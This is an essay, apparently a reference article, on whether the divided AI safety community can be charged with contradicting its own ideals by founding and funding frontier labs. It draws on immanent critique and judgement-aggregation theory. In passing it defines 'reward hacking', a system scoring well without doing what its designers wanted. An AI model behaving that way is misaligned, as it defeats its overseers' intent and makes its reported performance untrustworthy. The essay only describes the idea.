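# Can AI safety, as a divided field, be charged with contradicting its own ideals?

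## The charge, the objection and what immanent critique is

AI safety is a field of researchers, organisations, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including human extinction. Its founding ideas came largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue goals of its own at humanity's expense. Some people who took this argument seriously later founded, funded or worked at the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Critics inside and outside the field say that it has betrayed its own ideals. Whether they are right depends partly on whom they accuse, because people in AI safety have long disagreed about whether anyone who fears such machines should help build them.

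### The charge

Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) state the charge plainly in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs. They write that the people who profess the most worry about AI are among the most determined to create it and grow rich from it. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who wanted to build a machine that could do anything the brain can do, to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his firm put £1.4 million into Hassabis's start-up, DeepMind. Elon Musk, who feared that such machines would destroy humanity and was angry at losing DeepMind to Google, founded OpenAI in late 2015 with Sam Altman and others. In 2021 Dario Amodei and about 15 engineers and scientists, unhappy with OpenAI's commercial direction, started Anthropic, where they planned to build AI under very tight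 controls. OpenAI and Anthropic thus both began as correctives to an existing lab, but each also added a competitor to what the field calls the race, in which competition pushes developers to move faster and take less care than they otherwise would.

The essayist Scott Alexander conceded in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022) that safety proponents started the best AI companies. Landau-Taylor was much harsher in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), writing of the whole coalition that "they have caused exactly the fate they claim they want to prevent". The dispute was still going in September 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs absurd, given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The same week, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced a decision to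 leave rather than contribute to a race between the two companies.

### The objection

The obvious reply is that these were different people. The lab founders thought careful developers should be the first to build superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at essentially every mental task), and those who thought nobody should build it did not found labs. Max Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) divides the field the same way, into a camp that wants to race to superintelligence safely and a camp that wants no race. Tegmark cites two public statements as evidence. In 2023 members of both camps, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In 2025 Tegmark invited the head of every American frontier lab to sign another statement, but none of them did. It called for a ban on developing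 superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

Tegmark is a party to the dispute. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement and a March 2023 open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began as the Singularity Institute and worked on how to make a superintelligent machine benevolent. Yudkowsky now wants AI development shut down. PauseAI is a campaign group. One of its organisers explained, in a discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, that its main demand is an international treaty.

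Many of these arguments are with people around Open Philanthropy, the largest early funder of AI safety, now called Coefficient Giving. It developed alongside effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks to do the most good by evidence and reasoning, and it mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Justen, whose employer receives some of that money, writes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that it has spent more than $530 million on AI risk since 2016. According to Justen, many people near Yudkowsky see Anthropic as one more company advancing a dangerous technology, and a hypocritical one, while many near Open Philanthropy see it as the cautious developer that might avert disaster.

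AI safety is divided, including over what its mistakes were. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked people in the field about its mistakes. Some named support for the leading AI companies, which had fed the race, and others named the campaign for a pause. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so the sample probably understates how far apart the factions are.

It is less clear that the division sorts people into two lasting groups. One reader replied to Tegmark's post that two incompatible strategies do not make two groups. This reader saw instead many confused individuals who disagree on one policy question and might yet change their minds. Another reader reported having changed theirs. They once wanted to build the technology before someone evil did, but gave up that view when they saw how hard the safety problem was. They still aim most of their technical ideas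 at keeping the racing camp from killing everyone. Yudkowsky, the best-known opponent of building superintelligence, made the introduction that got DeepMind its first major investor. The objection has to account for careers like these, which cross the division between the two groups.

### What "AI safety" has meant

The name adds to the confusion because it has covered different people at different times. David Krueger, a researcher who has long worked on extinction risk, writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015. He thinks they did so to gain legitimacy by including ordinary problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the paper that set the technical agenda, with Amodei as lead author, fits this account. It dealt with harmful accidents in badly designed real-world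 systems. One of its five problems was "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

The broadening of "AI safety" worked well enough to cause trouble. When Krueger became a research director at the British government's AI safety institute, the other research director was happy to be called an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. People had popularised the second phrase to stop the first from being diluted. Others had meanwhile moved to "AI alignment", meaning the problem of keeping a superintelligent system from turning on humanity. Krueger says "AI safety" has since become shorthand for the extinction problem again, though it still covers much else. Landau-Taylor describes nearly the same sequence as theft by outsiders with smaller worries, who took over first "safety" and then "alignment". Krueger's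 version is more convincing for the first step, because insiders wrote the 2016 agenda.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish the concept that members of the field would endorse from the one that guides their behaviour. If asked, many would say that AI safety is any work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. In practice, they often treat research on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal and keep the name for catastrophes that future systems might cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broad definition. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, show how much research it would cover. They searched databases of mainly peer-reviewed research up to November 2023, selected 383 papers, and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning mislabelled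 or unusual data that make systems go wrong. Their method left out the online forums where much of the argument about extinction takes place, so the review is a poor guide to the size of the extinction-minded part of the field. It does show that a great many people do AI safety research unconnected to that argument.

The charge is only worth discussing against the narrower field of AI safety, the people who work to prevent catastrophe, which is also the field with the factions in it. "AI safety" in the broad sense includes thousands of others, such as engineers who make image classifiers work despite bad labels. These engineers have usually neither warned of extinction nor helped to start a frontier lab, so they have not betrayed any ideals.

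### External, internal and immanent critique

A critic who says that a group is going wrong needs a standard to judge it by. Stahl (2013), in *What is Immanent Critique?*, sorts social criticism by where that standard comes from. External critique uses a standard that the critic justifies independently of the people or practice being criticized, such as a philosophical theory of justice. Internal critique uses ideals that the participants openly hold. Stahl's example is a country whose foreign-policy makers see themselves as supremely concerned with human rights worldwide, although the country's actions show no regard for those rights. The critic only has to compare the officials' view of themselves with what the country does, and doesn't have to prove that human rights matter.

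Both kinds of critique have a weakness. The target of an external critique can ask why they should care about a standard that someone else worked out. An internal critique avoids that question but establishes less, because showing that people's conduct does not match their ideals does not show which of the two should change. The officials could restore consistency by no longer talking about human rights. Internal critique also cannot be used against people who do wrong without professing any ideal against it.

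Immanent critique, which descends from Hegel and Marx, tries to improve on both of these approaches. The critic again takes the standard from the practice itself, but looks for norms that may go beyond what participants consciously believe, and wants to change both what they do and how they understand it. Fraser (2023), in *The Limits of Immanent Critique*, illustrates the difference with two critics of a society that believes in meritocracy. The internal critic objects that birth decides who rises when talent should, and thinks the society has failed to meet an ideal it could meet. The immanent critic thinks the society could never meet it, because a meritocracy permits unequal rewards as long as talent earns them, and the winners pass their advantages on to their children until inheritance counts for more than talent. Fraser calls a norm structurally self-undermining when adopting it leads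 to violations of it. A society that lives by such a norm is in what the tradition calls a practical contradiction.

The accusation against AI safety has an internal and an immanent version, and critics tend to conflate them. In the internal version, people said that nobody should rush to build dangerous machines and then rushed to build them, though they could have kept to what they said. In the immanent version, the ideal itself led to the harm. People who warned that superintelligence would be the most powerful thing anyone ever built also advertised it, and the belief that careless people must not control it gave careful people a reason to start a lab, which then made the race faster.

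Landau-Taylor comes close to this second version, and recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013, one of them then the head of MIRI, whether their awareness campaign might encourage the research it warned against. Both reportedly agreed that it might. This is one critic's memory, published twelve years later, and even if it is accurate, it shows only that the two leaders foresaw a risk. An immanent critic has to show that acting on the ideal tends to produce the race. The founding of three labs in eleven years suggests this but doesn't establish it, because the founders were also thinking about money and personal rivalries.

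### What the charge needs

Either version requires four things. The first is an ideal, such as the view that no one should race to build AI that nobody knows how to control. The second is conduct, in this case founding, funding and staffing companies that compete to build it. Third, the two must conflict, either because the conduct falls short of the ideal or because the ideal leads to the conduct. Fourth, both must belong to the same unit of analysis, meaning the person, organisation, community or practice to which the critic attributes them.

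Defenders can dispute any of these. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, disputed the conflict when he told Metz and colleagues that he saw nothing contradictory in his position, because the goal had been to reduce AI's downsides and never to stop or pause it. Someone who raises the objection from division can accept that Yudkowsky's circle came to hold the ideal, that Altman and Amodei built labs, and that building labs goes against the ideal, but denies that any one party both held the ideal and built a lab. Similarly, a town is not hypocritical for having both a temperance society and a brewery, though the charge would have more force if the society's treasurer owned the brewery.

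External critics, who judge the field by standards other than its own, can ignore this objection. If building superintelligence is wrong, it is wrong even for a founder who never opposed it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) treats AI safety as one community and ties it to anti-Blackness and a history of eugenics, and this criticism doesn't require anyone in the field to have violated their own ideals. The objection therefore clears nobody of having done harm. It applies only to the claim that AI safety fails by its own standards, and whether that claim holds depends on whether the unit being judged is the whole field or some part of it.

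There are four answers to the question of who or what can be charged with the contradiction. The most sceptical is that nothing larger than an individual can be guilty of it, since people who want safety-minded labs and people who oppose them simply disagree. Fraser's argument that the demand for coherence binds only agents supports this answer. Others would charge the whole community, because those who warned about AI and those who built it have shared members, money and friends. A narrower answer is to charge particular organisations and funders, which can hold a position and act on it, and so can contradict themselves much as a person can. The fourth is to charge the shared practice of warning, recruiting, funding and building that connects the factions, even where no single person or organisation both held the ideal and broke it.

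## The view that disagreement between groups is not contradiction

The most sceptical of the four answers is that a critic who calls the field hypocritical treats opposite opinions held by different people as if one person held them both.

### The goomba fallacy

Internet users call this mistake the goomba fallacy, after a meme that illustrated it with goombas, the mushroom-like enemies in the Super Mario games. Heddwen Newton's newsletter English in Progress describes it as seeing two contradictory opinions in an online community and deciding that everyone there is stupid, without noticing that different people hold them. In an older example, someone accused users of the technology forum Slashdot of hypocrisy for hating the film industry but loving Star Wars. Some users loudly hated the film industry and some loudly loved Star Wars, but nobody had shown that they were the same people.

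The accuser may have thought that individual users held both opinions, which anyone could check by reading their posts. Or the accuser may have thought that the forum as a whole held both, which reading more posts would not settle because it depends on whether a forum can have opinions at all. One of Newton's readers classed the second mistake as a fallacy of composition, which means wrongly giving a group the properties of its members, as in concluding that a basketball team has a mother because every player has one.

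*Opinionated take on EA and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the charge against AI safety by asking why "we" are friendly with Anthropic, which advances the frontier and openly aims to build artificial general intelligence. One reader, who claimed no inside knowledge, replied that effective altruists are split between those who want to work on safety inside the labs and those who want to oppose the labs. If so, Anthropic's supporters and the people who fear it are largely different people. The reader did not think the split explained everything, and also suspected a sunk-cost fallacy after Open Philanthropy had put so much money into OpenAI.

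### The expert panel and the opinion poll

A group can be inconsistent even when all of its members are consistent. Fraser takes an example from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. A government asks three experts for advice on global warming, and they have to judge three propositions. The first is that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels exceed 6,500 million metric tons of carbon a year. The second is that if emissions exceed this threshold, the global temperature will rise by at least 1.5 °C over the next three decades. The third is that the temperature will rise by that much. The panel adopts whatever most of its members believe.

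| | Emissions exceed the threshold | If they do, the temperature will rise by at least 1.5 °C | The temperature will rise by at least 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | True | True | True |
| Expert 2 | True | False | False |
| Expert 3 | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

Expert 2 thinks emissions are above the threshold but does not think this will cause so much warming. Expert 3 thinks emissions above the threshold would cause that much warming but that actual emissions are lower. Each can therefore reject the forecast without inconsistency, but the panel cannot, because it has accepted both premises from which the forecast follows.

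Fraser then imagines that a pollster puts the same propositions to members of the public and gets the same pattern of answers. Her intuition is that the panel ought not to believe what it does, but that nothing is wrong with the public. The panel's members are all committed to a "thick shared project", guiding the government's climate policy, which plausibly makes the panel a group agent, meaning a group that can itself hold positions and act on them. The people in the poll have no such project. Rationality requires only that each of them be consistent. Fraser concludes that the coherence requirement, the demand that beliefs and aims should not conflict, applies only to agents.

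She applies the same reasoning to aims, which matters for the immanent version of the charge, in which AI safety's own ideals helped to cause the race. In her example, John adopts a rule for updating his beliefs and becomes so nervous about it that he can no longer follow it. He is being irrational, because he adopted the rule in order to follow it and has made himself less able to do so. A society usually comes to live by its norms without having adopted them for any purpose. There is nothing wrong with a system working against its own "aim" if that word only means what the system normally produces. A car engine, for example, produces heat and also contains a cooling system. If AI safety is like a society in this respect, the field has not been incoherent, even if its warnings helped to start the labs and the result is disastrous.

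Fraser admits that she has no conclusive argument against treating large social systems as agents, and defenders of immanent critique have replies to her. She was writing about capitalism and similar social orders, which she thinks resemble ecosystems more than corporations or clubs. AI safety is far smaller than capitalism and its members know one another much better, so it could resemble either an ecosystem or a corporation or club.

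### The same table for AI safety

The next table applies the example to AI safety. It is an illustration and not data, and it assumes three factions of equal size.

| | Intensifying the race is wrong | Founding another lab intensifies the race | Founding another lab is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstainers | True | True | True |
| Standard-setters | True | False | False |
| Contenders | False | True | False |
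| Majority | True | True | False |

The abstainers accept all three propositions and start no labs. The standard-setters agree that intensifying the race is wrong, but think a careful lab would not do so. They could use an argument that Justen attributes to Anthropic's defenders, that a safety-minded company at the frontier can make commitments its rivals then feel pressure to match. The contenders accept that a new lab would speed things up, but think this is justified if it helps careful people win. They might argue, like the racing camp in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, that superintelligence is inevitable and that their own side had better build it first.

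No faction in this imaginary field contradicts itself. But most people in the field think intensifying the race is wrong, most think another lab would intensify it, and most see nothing wrong with founding one. A critic who looked at these majority views might well accuse the field of hypocrisy, even though no one in it is a hypocrite.

Real factions have produced this pattern. List, in *Collective Wisdom*, retells the political theorist Jon Elster's account of the French Constituent Assembly of 1789, which had to choose between one legislative chamber and two. The moderates supported two chambers because they wanted to stabilise the regime and thought two chambers would do so. The radicals also wanted stability but opposed two chambers because they thought two would undermine it. The reactionaries opposed two chambers because they thought two would bring stability, which they did not want.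 Most members therefore wanted stability and most thought two chambers would bring it, but most opposed having two chambers. The Assembly voted only on the chambers, so its inconsistency never appeared in the record.

The contradiction in the AI table arises because the people who would found labs disagree about why founding one is permissible. List shows that majority opinion stays consistent whenever the members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, everyone who accepts it stands to one side of everyone who rejects it. The three AI factions cannot be lined up this way. Each is alone in its answer to one of the propositions, so each would have to stand at one of the line's two ends, and there is no room for the third.

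If the field had only two camps, as in Tegmark's division, the majority view would be that of the larger camp, and it would be consistent as long as that camp was. A critic could then find a contradiction only by combining one camp's opinions with the other's conduct, which is the goomba fallacy. However, some people fit neither camp. One reader complained that Tegmark didn't seem to understand a position that favours global coordination, favours safety work in case coordination fails, and holds that a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. Someone could consistently hold all of these views while working at a lab and hoping that every lab will stop.

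### Whether AI safety is more like the panel or the poll

The French Assembly also shows that having factions isn't enough to clear a group of the charge of incoherence. It was as divided as AI safety is, but List still counts it as having failed to be coherent, because it had members and a way of voting. For List, a group can form judgements only if it has an organisational structure for producing them, such as a vote or a procedure for agreeing on a joint report. An expert panel and a central bank's interest-rate committee have such a structure, but a crowd of pedestrians does not.

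AI safety has no such structure. Nobody keeps a list of its members, and Tegmark could describe them only as people who identify themselves as part of the community. A person's employer does not reliably indicate their faction either. Someone at one of the top companies told Tegmark that they would have signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence if they had not feared for their career.

The field also has no procedure for adopting positions. *Big Picture AI Safety* relied on interviews with 17 experts to learn what the community believed about strategy, because many of their opinions existed only in their heads and in lunchtime conversations at labs and coworking spaces. The nearest equivalents to an expert panel's report in AI safety are public statements, which commit only the people who sign them. Both of Tegmark's camps could sign the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which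 took no position on whether anyone should found a lab.

A critic could try to work out the field's position by combining its members' opinions, but would first have to choose a method for combining them. List and the economist Franz Dietrich proved that every method has a serious drawback when the propositions are logically connected in certain ways. If a method accepts any combination of consistent individual opinions, gives a yes or no on every proposition, treats all propositions alike and always produces a consistent result, then the result is either always what one particular person thinks or always the opposite.

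Groups that dislike this can leave some questions open, for example by requiring a large majority. In the AI table, a rule that required more than two thirds would leave the field with no position on any of the three propositions, so the critic could not charge it with contradicting itself.

A panel's third feature is a joint project, and AI safety comes closer to having one. Justen writes that AI safety "is not a monolith", but also describes AI "tribes" as groups whose members share core beliefs, camaraderie, and infrastructure such as annual events, funders and online forums. People who answer an opinion poll share none of these. One of Tegmark's readers thought that the field's goal was much more widely shared than any strategy for reaching it. Another thought that the two camps had very different aims, and welcomed the 2025 statement because it broke up an alliance between them that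 had rested on confusion.

Both readers may be right, because the answer depends on how one describes the project. Nearly everyone in the field wants to prevent a catastrophe, but only some want to prevent superintelligence. Fraser does not say how much of a project people must share for their group to be an agent. Justen's history suggests that people in this field have come to share less. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the movement grew well beyond the circles around Yudkowsky and Open Philanthropy and took on other worries, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few companies.

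AI safety has a community and a loosely shared goal, but it cannot adopt positions as a field, so it cannot adopt two that conflict. This doesn't apply to the labs, funders and institutes within it, which have boards and staff and do adopt positions.

### Who treated AI safety as one thing in 2026

In September 2026 American politicians began to talk about AI safety as though it were a single organisation. In the days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September, the heads of several labs called for slower development. The Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations pushing for tougher regulation.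 *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) interprets the attacks as an attempt to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it turns into law.

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets using keyword searches and AI tools. He identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine rose sharply after Coxon's resignation. Some of the accounts accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign to promote left-wing or globalist agendas or to entrench the power of OpenAI and Anthropic.

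Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to get their message about AI risk to the public. But shared funding does not show that the groups have a common plan. A campaign to entrench Anthropic would need somebody to direct it, and it would be strange for it to include the people around Yudkowsky who call Anthropic a hypocrite.

The same caution applies to Johnston's own suspicion that the backlash was coordinated. He traced much of it to accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, but he also found commentators with no known industry ties, and a few on the left who dismiss fears about safety as industry hype. Because he searched for accounts that pushed these attacks, his numbers cannot be used to estimate how many critics of AI safety treat the field as one campaign.

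Reporters were more careful than the politicians. Scribner wrote that effective altruism had helped to shape and fund "parts of" the AI safety movement. He added that neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist, although Time magazine found deep ties to effective altruism among the company's early staff and funders. According to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), Trump's allies nevertheless set out to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". The movement they chose him to represent includes people who want to shut down frontier labs such as his.

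Other critics group these people by where their ideas came from. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, uses the label "TESCREAL", which the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined in 2023 for a series of overlapping movements that begins with transhumanism and ends with effective altruism and longtermism. This is a claim about shared origins, and it can be true even if the people grouped together now disagree about everything that matters. Yudkowsky's own views have also changed. Justen quotes him declaring in about 1998 that reaching the singularity, the point at which machines surpass people, as fast as possible was the "Interim Meaning of Life". He now calls for AI development to be shut down, and a critic who saw a contradiction between the two positions would be treating a change of mind as hypocrisy.

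Some people inside the movement also generalise about it, but based on who holds its money and power. Someone who shared *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that most of effective altruism, or at least the vast majority of its money, power and influence, belonged to the racing camp. They no longer thought of themselves as an effective altruist for this reason. Judging a movement's beliefs by its money instead of its members may be more realistic, since funders decide which organisations exist. But if those funders always thought that careful labs should be built, supporting one may have been a mistake without being a betrayal of their ideals.

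### A defence for any loose movement

The main problem with this view is that it would excuse almost any unorganised movement. Political parties and churches have members and official doctrines, so critics can hold them to what they have said. On this view, a movement without these could never be charged with contradiction, however much its parts work against one another. People in AI safety could even present themselves as one movement when they want money or recruits, then treat the labs as a separate group when someone complains about them.

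The defence also seems to apply within factions. The rows in Fraser's table are individual experts, but the rows in the AI table are factions, whose members are all assumed to agree. Real factions, like the field, have no membership list or voting procedure. If the field is too loose to contradict itself, so are its factions, and only individuals and organisations can be charged with contradiction. Some of those may well be inconsistent. Anyone who believed that intensifying the race was wrong and that another lab would intensify it, but then helped to found one, cannot use other people's disagreement as an excuse.

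Fraser's two examples also differ in whether anyone relies on the group's views. A government relies on the panel's advice, but nobody has to act on the combined opinions of the public. Suppose the three experts dissolved the panel but kept the same office and funder and went on advising the government separately. Most of them would still say that emissions were above the threshold, most would say that such emissions cause dangerous warming, and most would say that no dangerous warming was coming. By Fraser's test, nothing would be wrong any more, because the panel would no longer exist. Yet the government would be getting the same useless advice. It could still hold the experts collectively responsible for the results, since Fraser accepts that a group can be responsible without being an agent.

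## The view that the community as a whole can be charged

In his 2022 essay, Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as members of one "fossil fuel community". Exxon would work on fossil fuel "capabilities" and Greenpeace on fossil fuel "safety". They would all attend the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might tire of protesting and go into coal. Alexander thought AI safety worked this way. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, and people who hoped to delay superintelligence were excited for friends who took jobs building it.

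If anything, the comparison understates the ties. Alexander wrote that alignment people "keep creating" AI companies and leading investment in them, whereas environmentalists did not found Exxon. He reckoned that most of the $580 million Anthropic had recently raised came from effective altruists and from rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Anyone who wants to charge the whole community can start from these ties. Its members fund, hire and befriend one another, unlike the strangers in an opinion poll, so it can look evasive when they answer complaints about the labs by saying that opinions differ.

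Alexander did not go so far as to make this charge. He thought the case for turning against the labs was weak, and his essay is better evidence of how closely the two sides coexisted in 2022 than of any betrayal.

### Homes, jobs and funders

Some of the closest ties are between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. According to Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026), Dario and Daniela Amodei lived in an effective altruist group house in the mid-2010s with Holden Karnofsky, one of the movement's founders, and Daniela married Karnofsky in 2017. Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, adds that Dario Amodei and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano shared a house with Karnofsky while they were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. In *Leaving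 Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith describes leaving the funder, where he had worked full-time since 2019, to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude.

This funder and this lab are clearly connected, but Yudkowsky doesn't share those ties. Vox reports that he believes Anthropic will probably get us all killed.

People in the field have argued about how much such differences matter. In one exchange on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, a commenter objected to lumping MIRI and Lightcone, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, together with Open Philanthropy. Another compared this to an Episcopalian telling a non-Christian that Episcopalians have little to do with Baptists, since the differences seem huge from inside and small from outside. This second commenter suggested judging whether factions belong together by how fiercely they fight and how many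 policies they support in common. By the second measure, AI safety looks fairly united, since its factions often work together to promote AI legislation or research into how models work. A defender of Lightcone replied that the fighting was worse than outsiders realised, and that Open Philanthropy could not fund Lightcone at all.

These tests are sensible, but they measure whether groups are allies. Allies who want the same law can still disagree about whether Anthropic should exist, and the charge of contradiction depends on that disagreement.

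The answer may also depend on the year. Lightcone's defender accepted that the factions had once looked more like a shared power base, but thought much had changed since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor. If the defender is right, critics of what the community did in 2015 or 2021 are criticizing a more united group than critics of what it does now.

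### An epistemic community

Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning one with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. In their account, effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously) and the study of extinction risk drew these communities together.

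They studied four ways people build and maintain this community: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They mainly found that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They also describe how FTX's charitable fund gave the field large sums in 2022, then dissolved when the exchange went bankrupt. The community carried on, which suggests that it did not depend only on one donor's money.

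Ahmed and colleagues open their article with an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and decides to work on the risks of AI. The student takes a job building large language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading forum papers on making such models safer. They say this is close to a path real people take. That is a problem for the view that the people who warn about AI and the people who build it are different, because the student does both.

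It is less useful to someone who wants to charge the community. The student may never have believed that building such models was wrong, and if they did, the contradiction is theirs rather than the community's. Fraser considers a similar argument that immanent critics might make, that members of a society absorb its conflicting norms and so become incoherent themselves. She doubts that this would still be social criticism, since all the fault would lie with individuals.

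An epistemic community also doesn't need to hold a position on whether to build labs. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes an epistemic norm as a concrete standard for when researchers should accept, share or challenge a claim. Two AI researchers can trust the same forecasts and the same forum and still disagree about whether a careful company would make things better, just as two judges can apply the same rules of evidence and reach opposite verdicts. Ahmed and colleagues asked how the community sustains itself, and a good answer to that question would not settle this disagreement.

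Research publications show a boundary around the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses more than 6,000 papers to map who writes with whom in AI safety and in AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as discrimination. Its author network includes the 4,564 people with more than one paper. They mostly collaborated within their own field, and the connections between the two fields were fragile. But almost any group looks united when compared with a more distant one, and this comparison cannot show how safety researchers divide among themselves. The map also misses most campaigners and funders, who seldom write research papers.

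### How much of the talent works at Anthropic

In a 2026 argument on LessWrong about whether critics could fairly group effective altruists with Anthropic's leaders, one commenter wrote that more than half of the safety people in effective altruism, weighted by talent, worked at Anthropic. When challenged, the commenter gave a figure of about 55%.

The commenter had kept spreadsheets over the years and checked the number with other people. The commenter's list of organisations with full-time safety staff gave a share substantially above half, but the commenter thought this was an overcount. The commenter did not explain how to weight people by talent, or who counts as being in effective altruism. The person who had asked for the source was sceptical, especially if the figure was meant to include people with non-technical skills.

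Definitions like these can change the answer a great deal. In a separate argument, a recruiter for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said that only two or three of its staff had held full-time technical safety jobs before they joined. Someone else counted long-standing members of the AI safety community instead, and named 14 on the staff list. Others agreed with the recruiter that Anthropic had taken far more of the field's talent than METR had. The recruiter listed 30 people at Anthropic with years of technical safety experience, 21 of whom had worked on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

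The 55% figure is therefore a rough personal estimate, but Anthropic probably does employ a very large share of experienced safety researchers. That doesn't settle whether the community as a whole can be charged. The estimate covers only effective altruists, so it leaves out opponents of the labs who don't belong to that movement. And if most of Anthropic's veterans came from other labs, they already worked for companies that built frontier AI, so they were not abandoning a belief that nobody should build it.

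Another commenter replied that people can overlap a lot socially and still hold very different views. For example, MIRI's former head now works at Open Philanthropy, but nobody thinks the two organisations agree. The commenter thought Anthropic's leaders had very different views from most effective altruists who work on AI safety.

The first commenter's argument from deference is stronger than the one from friendship. Employees tend to defer to their employer, and other people defer to the employees, so a company that hires half a movement's experts can shape what the movement thinks. The field has no votes or official doctrine, but it would not need them to have a collective view if everyone in it deferred to one person. That person's opinions would be the community's opinions, and a critic could check whether they were consistent.

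AI safety has never had a single authority that everyone defers to. The people who defer to Yudkowsky do not defer to Amodei, and many people defer to neither. Deference makes it easier to attribute a view to Anthropic and its admirers, but people outside that circle can then more easily say that the view isn't theirs.

### Whether the community created OpenAI

Another LessWrong commenter first voted against the claim that it is "as if" the AI safety community created OpenAI, then withdrew the vote after deciding that the claim was true enough. The commenter's reasoning combined three links between the community and the company: the community had influenced the founders, a founder was a member, and other members had endorsed the company.

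There is strong evidence that the field influenced OpenAI's founding. Musk expected AI to be a huge deal largely because of Bostrom and the people around him. That expectation helped persuade him to found OpenAI when Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, told him that Hassabis could not be trusted with a machine as capable as a human. Brockman was still using the field's language in 2018, when he wrote to Musk that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies.

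Yet influence alone does not make the community inconsistent. Suppose a journalist reports that a bank has a weak vault, and a reader robs it. The journalist may have been careless, but neither robbed the bank nor approved of the robbery. Influence matters more to an immanent critic, but one founder's story is not enough to show that the community's warnings tend to produce a race.

The case for Musk's membership rests mainly on his $10 million donation to Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which he announced on stage at an AI safety event. The commenter recognized that this is weak evidence, because a charity may ask any sympathetic rich person for money. Even if Musk was a member, his actions would not commit the whole community, just as a doctor who opens a casino does not commit the medical profession to gambling. The commenter rightly asked whether Musk was acting on the community's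 behalf, but gave no evidence that anyone had asked him to. His membership would help a critic accuse Musk himself of contradiction, since he feared such machines and then helped found a company to build them.

The commenter considered endorsement the deciding link. Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* presented OpenAI's founding as good news, so the commenter inferred that a significant part of the community had approved. Of the three links, this one comes closest to supporting a charge of contradiction, because approving of something means taking a position on it. People who approved of a new lab while condemning a race may have held conflicting positions.

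The law has a similar idea, called ratification. If someone signs a contract in a company's name without permission and the company later approves it, the contract binds the company. This works because the signer claimed to act for the company and the company is able to approve the contract. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to make AI safe, but that is not the same as claiming to act for the AI safety community, which had no way to authorise them or to approve OpenAI afterwards. Tegmark could approve it only for himself. Endorsement therefore supports a charge only against those who endorsed OpenAI, and only if they thought at the time that it would feed a race. Many of them may have hoped a nonprofit would do the opposite.

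The commenter added that some company like OpenAI would probably have appeared anyway. That may reduce the community's share of the blame for the race, but it doesn't affect whether the community contradicted its ideals. A pacifist who takes a job in an arms factory has gone against pacifism even if someone else would have taken the job.

### Responsibility without an agent

Someone who accepts all this can still make the weaker claim that the community helped to bring about the race and can be blamed for that, even if it never held a position it could contradict.

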